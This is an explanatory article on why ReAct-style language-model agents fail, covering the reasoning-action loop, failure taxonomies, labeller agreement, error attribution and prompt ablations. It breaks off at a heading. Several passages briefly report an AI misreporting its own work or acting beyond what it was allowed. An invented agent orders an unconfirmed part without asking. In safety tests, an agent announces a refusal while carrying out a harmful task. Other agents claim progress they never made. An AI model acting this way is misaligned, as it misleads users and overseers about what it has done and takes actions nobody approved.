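# How ReAct agents fail when reasoning and action are interleaved

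## How a reasoning-and-acting agent works and what its designer cannot see

A language model only produces text. To have it do things such as search a database or edit a file, programmers wrap it in software that reads its output, carries out any action the output requests and returns the result as text. The model and software together make an agent. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a way of running an agent in which the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, requests an action and reads the result. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name. Commercial agents in 2026 look rather different but run recognisably the same loop.

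A *thought* is text the agent writes for itself. An *action* is an output, usually a tool call, that the surrounding software carries out, and an *observation* is what the tool or environment returns. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, including its own earlier thoughts and actions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one run. The *scaffold* is the software around the model, which runs the actions, returns the observations, trims the history when it grows too long and stops the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

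### The loop, formally

Yao and colleagues start from a standard set-up. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of possible actions. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action given the context, and the context is the history so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The right action may depend on a long inference over $c_t$, and a model that has to go straight from context to action often chooses the wrong one. ReAct therefore enlarges the action space from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought $\hat{a}_t \in L$ changes nothing in the outside world, so it produces no observation. It is only added to the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

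A thought is an unusual kind of action because a wrong one does no immediate damage, but every later step is conditioned on it.

*Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) treats the loop as a single probability kernel applied over and over, with each new thought and observation concatenated onto the state. With the environment written in explicitly, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, given the opening request, is

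$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(\hat{a}_t \mid c_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened in the environment up to that point and $E$ is the chance that the environment returns a given observation (for a thought, which brings none, the factor is simply 1). The designer shapes $\pi$ by picking a model and writing a prompt. $E$ belongs to the world. And $c_t$, the thing $\pi$ depends on, consists mostly of earlier draws from both.

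In the original question-answering experiments, the agent had only three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, with no training for the task. The researchers wrote a few complete trajectories by hand, six for one set of questions and three for another, and put them in the prompt as *exemplars*, worked examples for the model to imitate. The scaffold limited each run to seven or five steps, depending on the task. ReAct beat a version without thoughts on all four of the paper's benchmarks.

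### One changed observation

In an invented example, an office agent has three tools, which read the equipment register, search a supplier's catalogue and place orders. A user asks it to order a new filter for the third-floor coffee machine and spend no more than $40.

The agent writes that it needs the machine's model number and looks up the third floor in the register. The observation is "K200". It then writes that it should find a filter for a K200, searches the catalogue, and gets "F-20, fits K200, $18, in stock". Its next thought is that $18 is under the limit. It orders one F-20, the order tool returns a confirmation number, and the agent reports that the filter is on its way.

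With everything else unchanged, the catalogue might instead reply, "No exact match. Similar items: F-30, fits K300, $22, in stock." This reply is realistic, since the search tool in Yao and colleagues' experiments also returned similar titles when it found no page. A careful agent would stop here and ask. But an agent could plausibly write that the K200 and K300 belong to the same range, so the F-30 should fit, and then order one. The order tool would return a confirmation number that looks just like the one in the good run, and the agent would report that the filter is on its way.

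The register, the catalogue and the order tool all worked, and the prompt was clear. But the guess that the F-30 fits is now in the context, in the same plain text as the facts from the register. If someone then asks the agent to update the maintenance log, it may well record that the K200 takes an F-30.

### From exemplars to trained tool use

Few developers now teach a model to run the loop by showing it six examples. The 2022 paper had already tested further training as an alternative. With the smaller PaLM models, which had 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of the four methods compared when the models were only prompted, but best after they were trained further on 3,000 successful trajectories. Yao and colleagues also suggested combining ReAct with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results.

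The laboratories moved both reasoning and tool use into training. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models* describes the company's earlier o3 and o4-mini models as trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before responding. Models trained this way are called *reasoning models*. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude's training included thousands of successful trajectories with the exact tool definitions for common tools such as a command line or a text editor. The model emits a structured request containing a tool name and its arguments, the application runs the tool and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

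Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows where the thoughts go in this cycle by comparing the same task with and without interleaving. The task is to multiply 150 units by $50 and compare the total with average monthly revenue. Without interleaving, the model reasons once at the start, calls a calculator, calls a database and answers. With interleaving, it also writes a new thought after each tool's result. This second pattern is the thought, action, observation cycle of 2022, and current Claude models follow it by default.

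OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the same basic structure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it request by request. After each tool call, the scaffold appends the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the input, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. One turn may contain hundreds of calls, far more than a limit of seven would allow.

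Access to an agent's thoughts matters for finding failures, and it has narrowed since ReAct was introduced. Yao and colleagues considered it a strength of ReAct that a person could inspect the agent's reasoning and correct it mid-run by editing a thought. On current Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer gets at most a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models the summary field is empty by default. The full reasoning is encrypted, and the application must return it complete and unmodified during a tool loop. The designer therefore cannot read or edit part of the text that drives the next action, even with the whole transcript.

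The other change is that the scaffold *compacts* the context when it nears the model's maximum length, replacing older history with something shorter. The rule $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$ therefore holds only between compactions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, so a designer who has checked the opening request word by word cannot be sure that those words are still in the context at step 200.

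### What the designer sets and what the run settles

Most of what a designer controls fits in a short configuration file. Each setting leaves something open.

| The designer sets | The run settles |
|---|---|
| The model | Which of its many likely outputs it produces at each step |
| The prompt | What else stands in the context by step 10 or step 100 |
| The tools, their descriptions and their code | Which calls occur, in what order, with what arguments, and what comes back |
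| Permissions | Which refusals the agent runs into and what it tries instead |
| The stopping rule | What state the work is in when the run ends |

A failure is *invisible at design time* if it shows only when the loop runs in an environment, and inspecting the prompt, the tools, the code and single model outputs does not reveal it. Each step of a trajectory is an ordinary model call with some context, so after a run, someone who has that context can replay the step that caused the failure in isolation and may see it go wrong again. But nobody has that context before the run, because of three features of the loop.

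The designer cannot know observations in advance. The designer of the coffee-filter agent could read all of the catalogue tool's code without learning that the K200's filter is missing from the catalogue. Observations also go out of date. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give the example of a calendar agent that checks somebody's availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when the earlier answer may no longer be true. Both calls are correct when the agent makes them, and the fault comes from the delay between them, which occurs only when the agent runs.

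The agent's outputs also become its inputs, so an agent that writes down a wrong conclusion reads it again at every later step. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish component failures from "operational loop" failures, in which the closed loop goes wrong even though the individual outputs look plausible. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. This leads to an incorrect action, although no single component appears to have failed.

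Runs from the same starting point can follow different trajectories because a model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software samples from them. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured this with a three-tool ReAct agent and four models, running each of 200 questions ten times per model. Ten runs of a question produced on average between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model. The tools read from a fixed set of documents, so none of that variation came from the environment. With Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent of the four, runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The number of steps varied more on longer coding tasks with free use of a command line. Its standard deviation rose from 8–22% of the mean to 18–69%, even though Mehta had lowered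 the randomness setting (the *temperature*) from 0.7 to 0.5.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove this variation. In Mehta's small test, with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro settled on a single sequence of actions per question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences and Llama 2.3. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well be steadier, but a designer cannot count on it. The setting is also becoming less available, as Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default.

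Sampling is probably the least fundamental of the three features. If the tools always responded the same way and nothing was random, the agent would repeat a single trajectory, but someone would still have to run it once to find out which. With sampling, one run without failures does not show that the next run will also succeed.

A designer cannot feasibly check every path an agent might take. If an agent has ten plausible actions at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ paths, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. This rough estimate overstates the problem in one respect, because most paths are very unlikely; Mehta's agents kept to a few per question. But it counts only actions, and observations can vary too. The coffee-filter case went wrong because an identical action was followed by a different observation. If each observation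 could also take ten forms, there would be $10^{40}$ paths.

None of this shows that interleaving reasoning and action *caused* a given failure. A model that received the register entry and the catalogue's reply in one prompt might also guess that the F-30 fits. That guess would be an ordinary error of judgement that the loop only exposed. The later log entry is more likely to be a failure of the loop itself, because there the agent treats its own earlier guess as a fact. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, an experimenter has to keep the decision the same and vary the history that precedes it.

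### Where the definition stops

Many failures that people first notice at run time could have been spotted beforehand. The clearest example is a missing step limit. Anthropic's agent software defaults to "No limit" for both the number of turns and the total spend, so anyone who reads the configuration can see that only the model's own output will end the run.

A checker can also find subtler gaps by comparing the prompt with the tools. Barke and Murali imagine an agent whose prompt tells it to issue refunds but whose tools cannot show whether the returned item has arrived. The prompt and the tools each look harmless alone. They also offer a partial answer to the problem of the $10^{20}$ paths. The checker can reason about whole classes of states at once instead of following every path, deliberately including states that cannot occur, and flag any route by which a refund becomes possible before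 the evidence for it exists. Such a warning shows only that the configuration permits a bad run, not whether one will happen, and Barke and Murali hold that analysis before the run is insufficient alone.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces many run-time failures to code that calls a tool, retries it or accepts its result without a guard that keeps the agent's picture of the environment accurate. Designers could have found these causes in advance, but nobody had looked for them. The paper's checker, MalvaGuard, searches source code and prompts for the missing guards before anything runs.

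So the category depends on what the inspectors know to look for, and it shrinks as they learn. A rule that the order tool accepts only parts listed for the machine in the register would stop the F-30, but somebody has to think of the rule. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) is a study of eight weeks of failures in one production agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the novel incidents in advance, and the longest-lasting failures occurred in the connections between simple, correct parts. The zero is weak evidence against the tests, since an incident that a test had prevented would never have entered the record. It is more informative that the same defences blocked 87% of the incidents from recurring, which means that most of the unforeseen failures could be checked for once somebody had seen them.

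## What labelled transcripts show about how agents fail

The most direct way to find unforeseen failures is to read transcripts of failed runs and label what went wrong. The labels show what kinds of failure occur and, with enough transcripts, how often. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a reader sees only the run that happened and has to imagine how it would have gone if something had been different.

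### The original ReAct study

Yao and colleagues published such labels when they introduced ReAct, using transcripts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In a second test, FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. They ran PaLM-540B on both tests with ReAct, with searches but no thoughts ("acting only"), and with written reasoning but no access to Wikipedia ("reasoning only"). They also tried self-consistency, which samples 21 chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

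| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, falling back to self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, falling back to ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

These scores are out of date. Even in 2022, systems trained specifically for the two tests reached 67.5% and 89.5%. Oddly, ReAct scored lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA, even though only ReAct could look things up.

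On ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks, ReAct's best prompt solved 71% of 134 new games, against 45% for the best acting-only prompt. The choice of exemplars mattered almost as much as the thoughts, since success rates across ReAct's six prompts ranged from 48% to 71%.

To understand the HotpotQA result, the researchers sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories each from ReAct and from reasoning alone, and labelled all 200 by hand. The table gives their labels for the failures. Multiplying a label's share of failures by the method's failure rate gives its share of all questions. For example, ReAct got 72.6% of questions wrong and 47% of its sampled failures were reasoning errors, so these errors affected 0.726 × 0.47, or about 34% of all questions.

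| Label | ReAct, share of failures | ReAct, share of all questions | Reasoning only, share of failures | Reasoning only, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 34% | 16% | 11% |
| Uninformative search | 23% | 17% | – | – |
| Hallucination | 0% | 0% | 56% | 40% |
| Label ambiguity | 29% | 21% | 28% | 20% |

Label ambiguity means the model's answer was right but was worded differently from the reference answer. If those answers counted as correct, both methods would have answered about half the questions correctly, and the gap between them would shrink from two points to less than one.

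With only about 50 failures per method, the 95% interval for reasoning errors runs from roughly 34% to 61% for ReAct (47% observed) and from 8% to 29% for reasoning alone (16% observed). The intervals do not overlap, so ReAct probably did make more reasoning errors, but the samples are too small to establish that it made three times as many. ReAct's true hallucination rate among failures could be as high as about 7%, although the observed rate was 0%, and 6% of its *correct* answers rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts (14% for reasoning alone). The ReAct percentages also cannot come from whole counts out of 50, since 47% of 50 is 23.5. Counts of 24, 12 and 15 out of 51 would match if the percentages were rounded down, but that is a guess.

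Yao and colleagues argued that having to alternate thoughts with searches left the model less free in how it built up its reasoning. The labels are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. Each failure apparently got a single label, and most failures in the reasoning-only runs were labelled as hallucination. Some of those runs might also have reasoned badly even with correct facts, but we can't tell from the labels how many. ReAct runs also had to work with useless search results, a problem that didn't arise in the reasoning-only runs. Experiments that change the prompt and hold the task fixed are a better test of the structure's effect.

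### Getting stuck

The "reasoning error" label includes a pattern that occurred often in ReAct and that the researchers considered specific to the method. The model repeated an earlier thought and action and could not work out a next step that would break the cycle. The published breakdown has no separate count of these runs.

Yao and colleagues suspected that agents repeat themselves because of greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the model's most probable next word. If a search returns nothing useful, the context is a few lines longer but otherwise the same, so the most probable next thought may well be the one the model just wrote, followed by the same search. Wikipedia then returns the same result, and the context now holds two copies of a pattern for the model to continue. With random sampling, the agent would have some chance of leaving the cycle at every step. The researchers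 proposed beam search instead, which compares several candidate continuations before choosing one, and left testing it to future work.

When ReAct reached its step limit without an answer, the question went to self-consistency, which raised the HotpotQA score from 27.4% to 35.1%. This fallback could only help runs that had produced no answer, so at least 7.7% of all questions must have ended without one, which is more than a tenth of ReAct's failures. Some of those runs may have been slow rather than stuck. The limit lost few correct answers, because fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories had used all seven steps. The reverse fallback, which turned to ReAct when no answer won at least half of the sampled chains, gave the best FEVER score.

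Agents can get stuck without writing any thoughts, and writing thoughts sometimes prevents this. In one of the paper's ALFWorld examples, the acting-only agent failed to register that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept producing impossible actions. The ReAct agent, which writes thoughts, succeeded at the same game.

Later tests also weaken the greedy-decoding explanation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests that public AI institutes from Singapore, Britain and seven other members of an international network ran together. In the cybersecurity part, two open-source models, identified only as E and F, had to find hidden strings of text using a command line and Python. The baseline temperature was 0.7, so the models were sampling rather than decoding greedily. A program searched the transcripts for *repetitive action*, defined as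 calling the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns. It found this in 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's.

The testers also counted *stagnant reasoning*, meaning consecutive thoughts with a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the overlap between two sets divided by their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Model F's rate was 3.6%, while Model E's was 55.3%. One model therefore repeated its actions more often than its thoughts, and the other did the opposite. The thresholds are arbitrary, but a gap this large suggests that stuck reasoning and stuck action are partly separate problems.

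When the testers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on one of the two benchmarks, it issued about 142% more distinct commands, but its average score fell by about 39%.

Anyone with the transcripts can reproduce counts like these, but a program that compares only the tool calls can misjudge which repeats are failures. A *loop failure*, strictly, is a repeated tool call that returns the same observation as before, so the step adds nothing. The report's definition of repetitive action ignores the observation. In its example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be progress in a game that moves the player one square at a time. The definition also misses an agent that alternates between two useless commands. In the example of stagnant reasoning, the agent decided to give up because the system was not responding to tool calls. It called the give-up tool, remained in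 the run, and then wrote nearly the same thought again. Its reasoning had certainly stalled, but it is unclear what better thought was available.

Some failures in these transcripts were not the agents' fault. The instructions for one task called a file encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task on every attempt. In the transcript the testers examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a browser. As with HotpotQA's ambiguous answers, someone had to look beyond the scores to find these problems.

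### One failure in several categories

The most widely used taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes fourteen failure modes in systems where several agents work on a task together. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the recorded failures. *Reasoning-action mismatch*, in which an action contradicts or does not follow from the reasoning written before it, made up 13.2%. The fourteen shares add up to 100%, so they measure how common each mode is among failures, not how likely a run is to contain it. Model F's 12.4% is a share of runs, so it can't be compared with these figures. A language model labelled most of the transcripts.

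*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten failure modes by where they show up in a trajectory. The reasoning failures are ignoring an instruction, relying on wrong or invented context, lacking information the task needs, and overlooking information already in the context. The control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing after the task is finished, and repeating steps. The action failures are actions that contradict the reasoning, tool calls that break the tool's specification, and errors when the tool runs.

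Both schemes have separate labels for repeating steps and for acting against one's own reasoning, but they classify these failures differently. Other studies also disagree on how to classify them. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) merged more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, and repetition appears in two of them.

| Study | Where repeated steps belong | Where actions that contradict the reasoning belong |
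|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Reasoning error | No separate label |
| Cemri and colleagues | System design | Misalignment between agents |
| Bi and colleagues | Control flow | Action |
| Albayaydh and colleagues | Tool-call errors; decline over long tasks | No cluster of its own |

When an agent runs the same search four times, the transcript doesn't settle whether to label the failure "reasoning error" or "control flow". The choice matters because each label points to a different remedy. A developer who reads "reasoning error" may look for a better model, while "control flow" suggests a scaffold that detects and stops repeated actions.

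Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that separate research teams arrived at overlapping categories. The overlap is fair evidence that the failures exist and that readers can recognise them, but little evidence of what causes them, since teams can agree that agents repeat themselves and still explain it in four different ways.

Labels with similar names also differ in breadth. The model that judges action mismatches for Bi and colleagues must also assess whether the action advances the task, and it may count an agent's claim of progress that never happened, so the label covers more than contradictions between reasoning and action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents that keep their information private from one another, matches two of its own categories to reasoning-action mismatch, failing to draw a conclusion and asserting a capability. A developer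 would fix these two failures in quite different ways.

The joint tests provide one of the few measurements of something close to reasoning-action mismatch in single agents. In the part by Seah and colleagues on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, agents had to give reasoning before each tool call, and human annotators judged whether the reasoning, actions and final output agreed. An agent that carried out a harmful task while announcing a refusal would fail this check. The lowest consistency rate was 84%, so in the worst case about one run in six was inconsistent. The check is broader than mismatch because it includes the final output, and it cannot show whether the written reasoning produced the action.

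### The mix depends on the task and the tools

The shares in any failure table also depend on the agents' tasks and resources. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents that debate an answer. It found more reasoning and tool failures on coding, finance and multi-step questions, while failures on simpler question sets more often concerned how the group reached consensus.

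In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,600 failed runs by models from early 2026. They took coding and database tasks that models could usually solve and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. The agents could ask a simulated colleague for the missing details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with full information, given three tries, and 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5.3%.

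The labels show that the models reached the same result in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and started work on a wrong assumption, much like the agent that ordered the F-30 filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions on the database tasks, but they were often too broad. With the option to ask, Gemini's share of completion failures on those tasks fell by 38 percentage points and its share of accuracy failures rose by 44. The GPT models' mix of failures hardly changed. A failure table from one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model fails with one more tool.

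To study failures that are invisible at design time, Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions and let it ask questions, but didn't let it explore the database. It identified 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. It found most of the gaps it could identify only after it had started work. The exception was contradictory information, which was often in the task description itself.

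### How well labellers agree

Agreement statistics have to allow for luck. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

An agreement score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Human annotators using the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88, which is high. The team's model annotator reached 0.77 against human experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that it was also 94% accurate, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the two figures together imply that chance agreement would already be about 74%. That is presumably because most of the fourteen failure modes are absent from most transcripts, so "absent" is usually the correct answer.

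Newer judges do about as well. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same main label as the reference annotation in 87.5% of cases. The best of four automated judges in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) agreed with human category labels with a kappa of 0.76.

Annotators disagree more when categories are finer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, annotators who had the taxonomy in front of them reached a Jaccard score of 0.82 on broad categories but only 0.73 on detailed ones. The study's automatic labeller agreed with the settled human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Its F1 scores were 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on detailed ones. A Jaccard score $J$ corresponds to an F1 score of $2J/(1+J)$, so the annotators' scores convert to roughly 0.90 and 0.84.

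Model judges can still do badly on a question that looks simpler. In the fraud and leakage tests of Seah and colleagues, two model judges only had to decide whether an agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. One described an agent starting a harmful task but labelled its behaviour an outright refusal. The annotators also sometimes interpreted the same trajectory differently. Judging safety depends on how one interprets the user's intentions, while a repeated step is visible in the transcript.

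Labels also depend on what the judge can see. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judges given only the final response and the correct answer disagreed about the detailed causes of failures. This is unsurprising, since the evidence for most causes is in the steps they could not read.

Labels can agree and still be wrong, so Bi and colleagues tested judges on failures with known causes. They injected a fault of a chosen type into successful runs and kept the 303 trajectories that passed a manual check. A plain model judge with the taxonomy in its prompt identified the right type in only 18% to 21% of cases. Their own system, AgentScope, converts the transcript into a structured graph and checks for each failure type separately. It reached 42% to 46%, under a scoring rule that accepts a match with any of the types it outputs.

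These numbers are far below the 87.5% and 94% above. Part of the gap may come from the judges, since the models here were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The injected failures were also spread fairly evenly over ten types, so a safe answer earned little. But there is a less comfortable possibility. Two labellers with the same handbook can agree on what a transcript *looks* like, and both can be wrong about what went wrong in it. (The even spread has a cost of its own. The collection cannot show how common each failure is in practice.)

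### Finding the step where a run went wrong

To fix an agent, a developer usually wants to know where the run went off course. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this question a formal definition. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. For a single agent, the *decisive error* is then the earliest mistake whose repair turns failure into success:

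$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Three experts read 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and judged what a correction would have changed, but they did not test those judgments by experiment. The work took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and they settled those by discussion.

The definition is flawed even in theory. If every action after step $t$ becomes correct, repairing the first mistake will rescue almost any run, so the rule tends to pick that mistake even when the agent could easily have recovered from it. The definition also treats success as certain, but an agent that samples its outputs might succeed in only six of ten reruns from the corrected step.

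Bi and colleagues give an example from one of the 184 logs. The annotators had marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. That was incomplete, but it was a reasonable stage in a search. By steps 11 and 15, the agent was repeatedly clicking the same page and seeing the same view, even after it had received new instructions. The run ended because a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. The failure could arguably be placed at step 4, at the loop that stopped progress, or at the blocked request.

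Other studies use other rules. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on laboratory benches, selects the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Bi and colleagues choose the failure that best explains the bad outcome. In the coffee-filter example, Zhang and colleagues' rule would select the guess that the F-30 fits. If the agent cannot cancel the order, the *EmbodiedLab* rule would select the order, because the agent could still have stopped and asked before placing it. Bi and colleagues' rule could support either choice. The earliest-error convention is still used, for example in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

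The choice of labelling rule also affects what a developer repairs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that the main problem in agent debates was often that agents kept their old answer after receiving corrections or new evidence. A label on the earliest error directs the developer to the initial mistake instead.

Model judges are far less reliable at identifying the decisive step in a failure than at identifying the failure's category. The best of three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o picked the annotated step an average of 14.2% of the time, while choosing a step at random would have averaged 11.6%. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell close to zero. On the logs from a hand-built system, the best score rose to 43% when any guess within five steps of the right one counted as correct. Judges were better at naming the responsible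 agent (53.5%), but that doesn't help when a system has only one agent.

Disagreement about the rule explains only some of this. Bi and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on the same logs were later steps in the chain of events that the annotated mistake had started. But the judges also struggled on the injected faults, where the location was much less open to dispute. The unmodified runs had succeeded, so the injected faults caused the failures. The evidence is less convincing for failures that span several steps, because the researchers created those by editing finished transcripts. Plain judges found the exact step for 1% to 18% of the injected faults, and AgentScope for 28% to 35%. GPT-5.1 was not consistently better at this than the older GPT-4o, although stronger judges have appeared since.

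Early mistakes can be the hardest to find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the decisive steps of two hand-built systems, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent, clustered near the start of the run, where the agents planned the task. For Magentic-One, the judge correctly identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Late failures often leave visible evidence, such as a web page that contradicts the agent's answer, while a poor plan looks reasonable until its consequences appear. For SWE-Agent, however, the judge's accuracy stayed fairly even from start to finish.

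*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that combining several automated judges does not by itself make the verdict reliable. It recommends that a person approve each attribution and record it as unresolved when the evidence fits more than one cause. Individual mistakes matter less in totals over many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent in a hand-built system made decisive errors most often, even though they were wrong about most individual steps. Totals are reliable only if the mistakes roughly cancel out, however. A judge that consistently overlooks early errors would make Magentic-One's planning look better than it was, no matter how many runs were counted.

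## Experiments that move, remove or lengthen the reasoning

Researchers can test what an agent's reasoning contributes by changing the reasoning, keeping the tasks the same and comparing the number of successes. An *ablation* strictly means removing a component, but researchers also use the word for experiments that move or replace one.

### Rewriting the exemplars

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested ReAct on ALFWorld, the household game from the original ReAct study, and changed only the exemplars in the prompt. The models copied the exemplars' pattern closely, so this also changed the thoughts they wrote during the game. When the exemplars contained no thoughts, the models wrote none.

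In an ordinary ReAct exemplar, the agent finds a spray bottle, then writes that it has found one and needs to take it next. The researchers moved all such thoughts into a single block before the first action. The agent can't know where anything is at that point, so they made the thoughts conditional, and the agent instead writes that once it finds a spray bottle, it needs to take it. In a vaguer version, they replaced the names of things with phrases such as "the object".

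Other versions kept the thoughts between the actions but changed their content. The *placebo* version replaced them with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." Another version reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. The *failure* version added two impossible actions to the exemplars, such as putting down a spray bottle that the agent hadn't picked up, along with the game's reply that nothing happens. One more version also added thoughts explaining these failures.

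The remaining changes were to the examples. The researchers replaced 36 names with synonyms, so a cabinet became a cupboard in the examples but stayed a cabinet in the game. They cut the example solutions to the fewest possible steps. They also took one or both examples from a different type of task, so an agent that had to heat something might see only examples of putting something away.

The same three researchers later published an expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which added more models, a second benchmark and agents that wrote no thoughts. The table gives the paper's success rates on ALFWorld, in percent.

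| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| At the front, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
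| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the March release of GPT-4 from 23.3% to 43.3% and helped the other OpenAI models, but lowered Claude 3 Opus from 56.6% to 50%. When both examples in the prompt came from another task, every model fell to between 0% and 6.6%. Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. In their view, the models mostly retrieve and adapt the examples in the prompt, so ReAct works only when the prompt includes an example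 close enough to the task.

### How well the conclusion holds up

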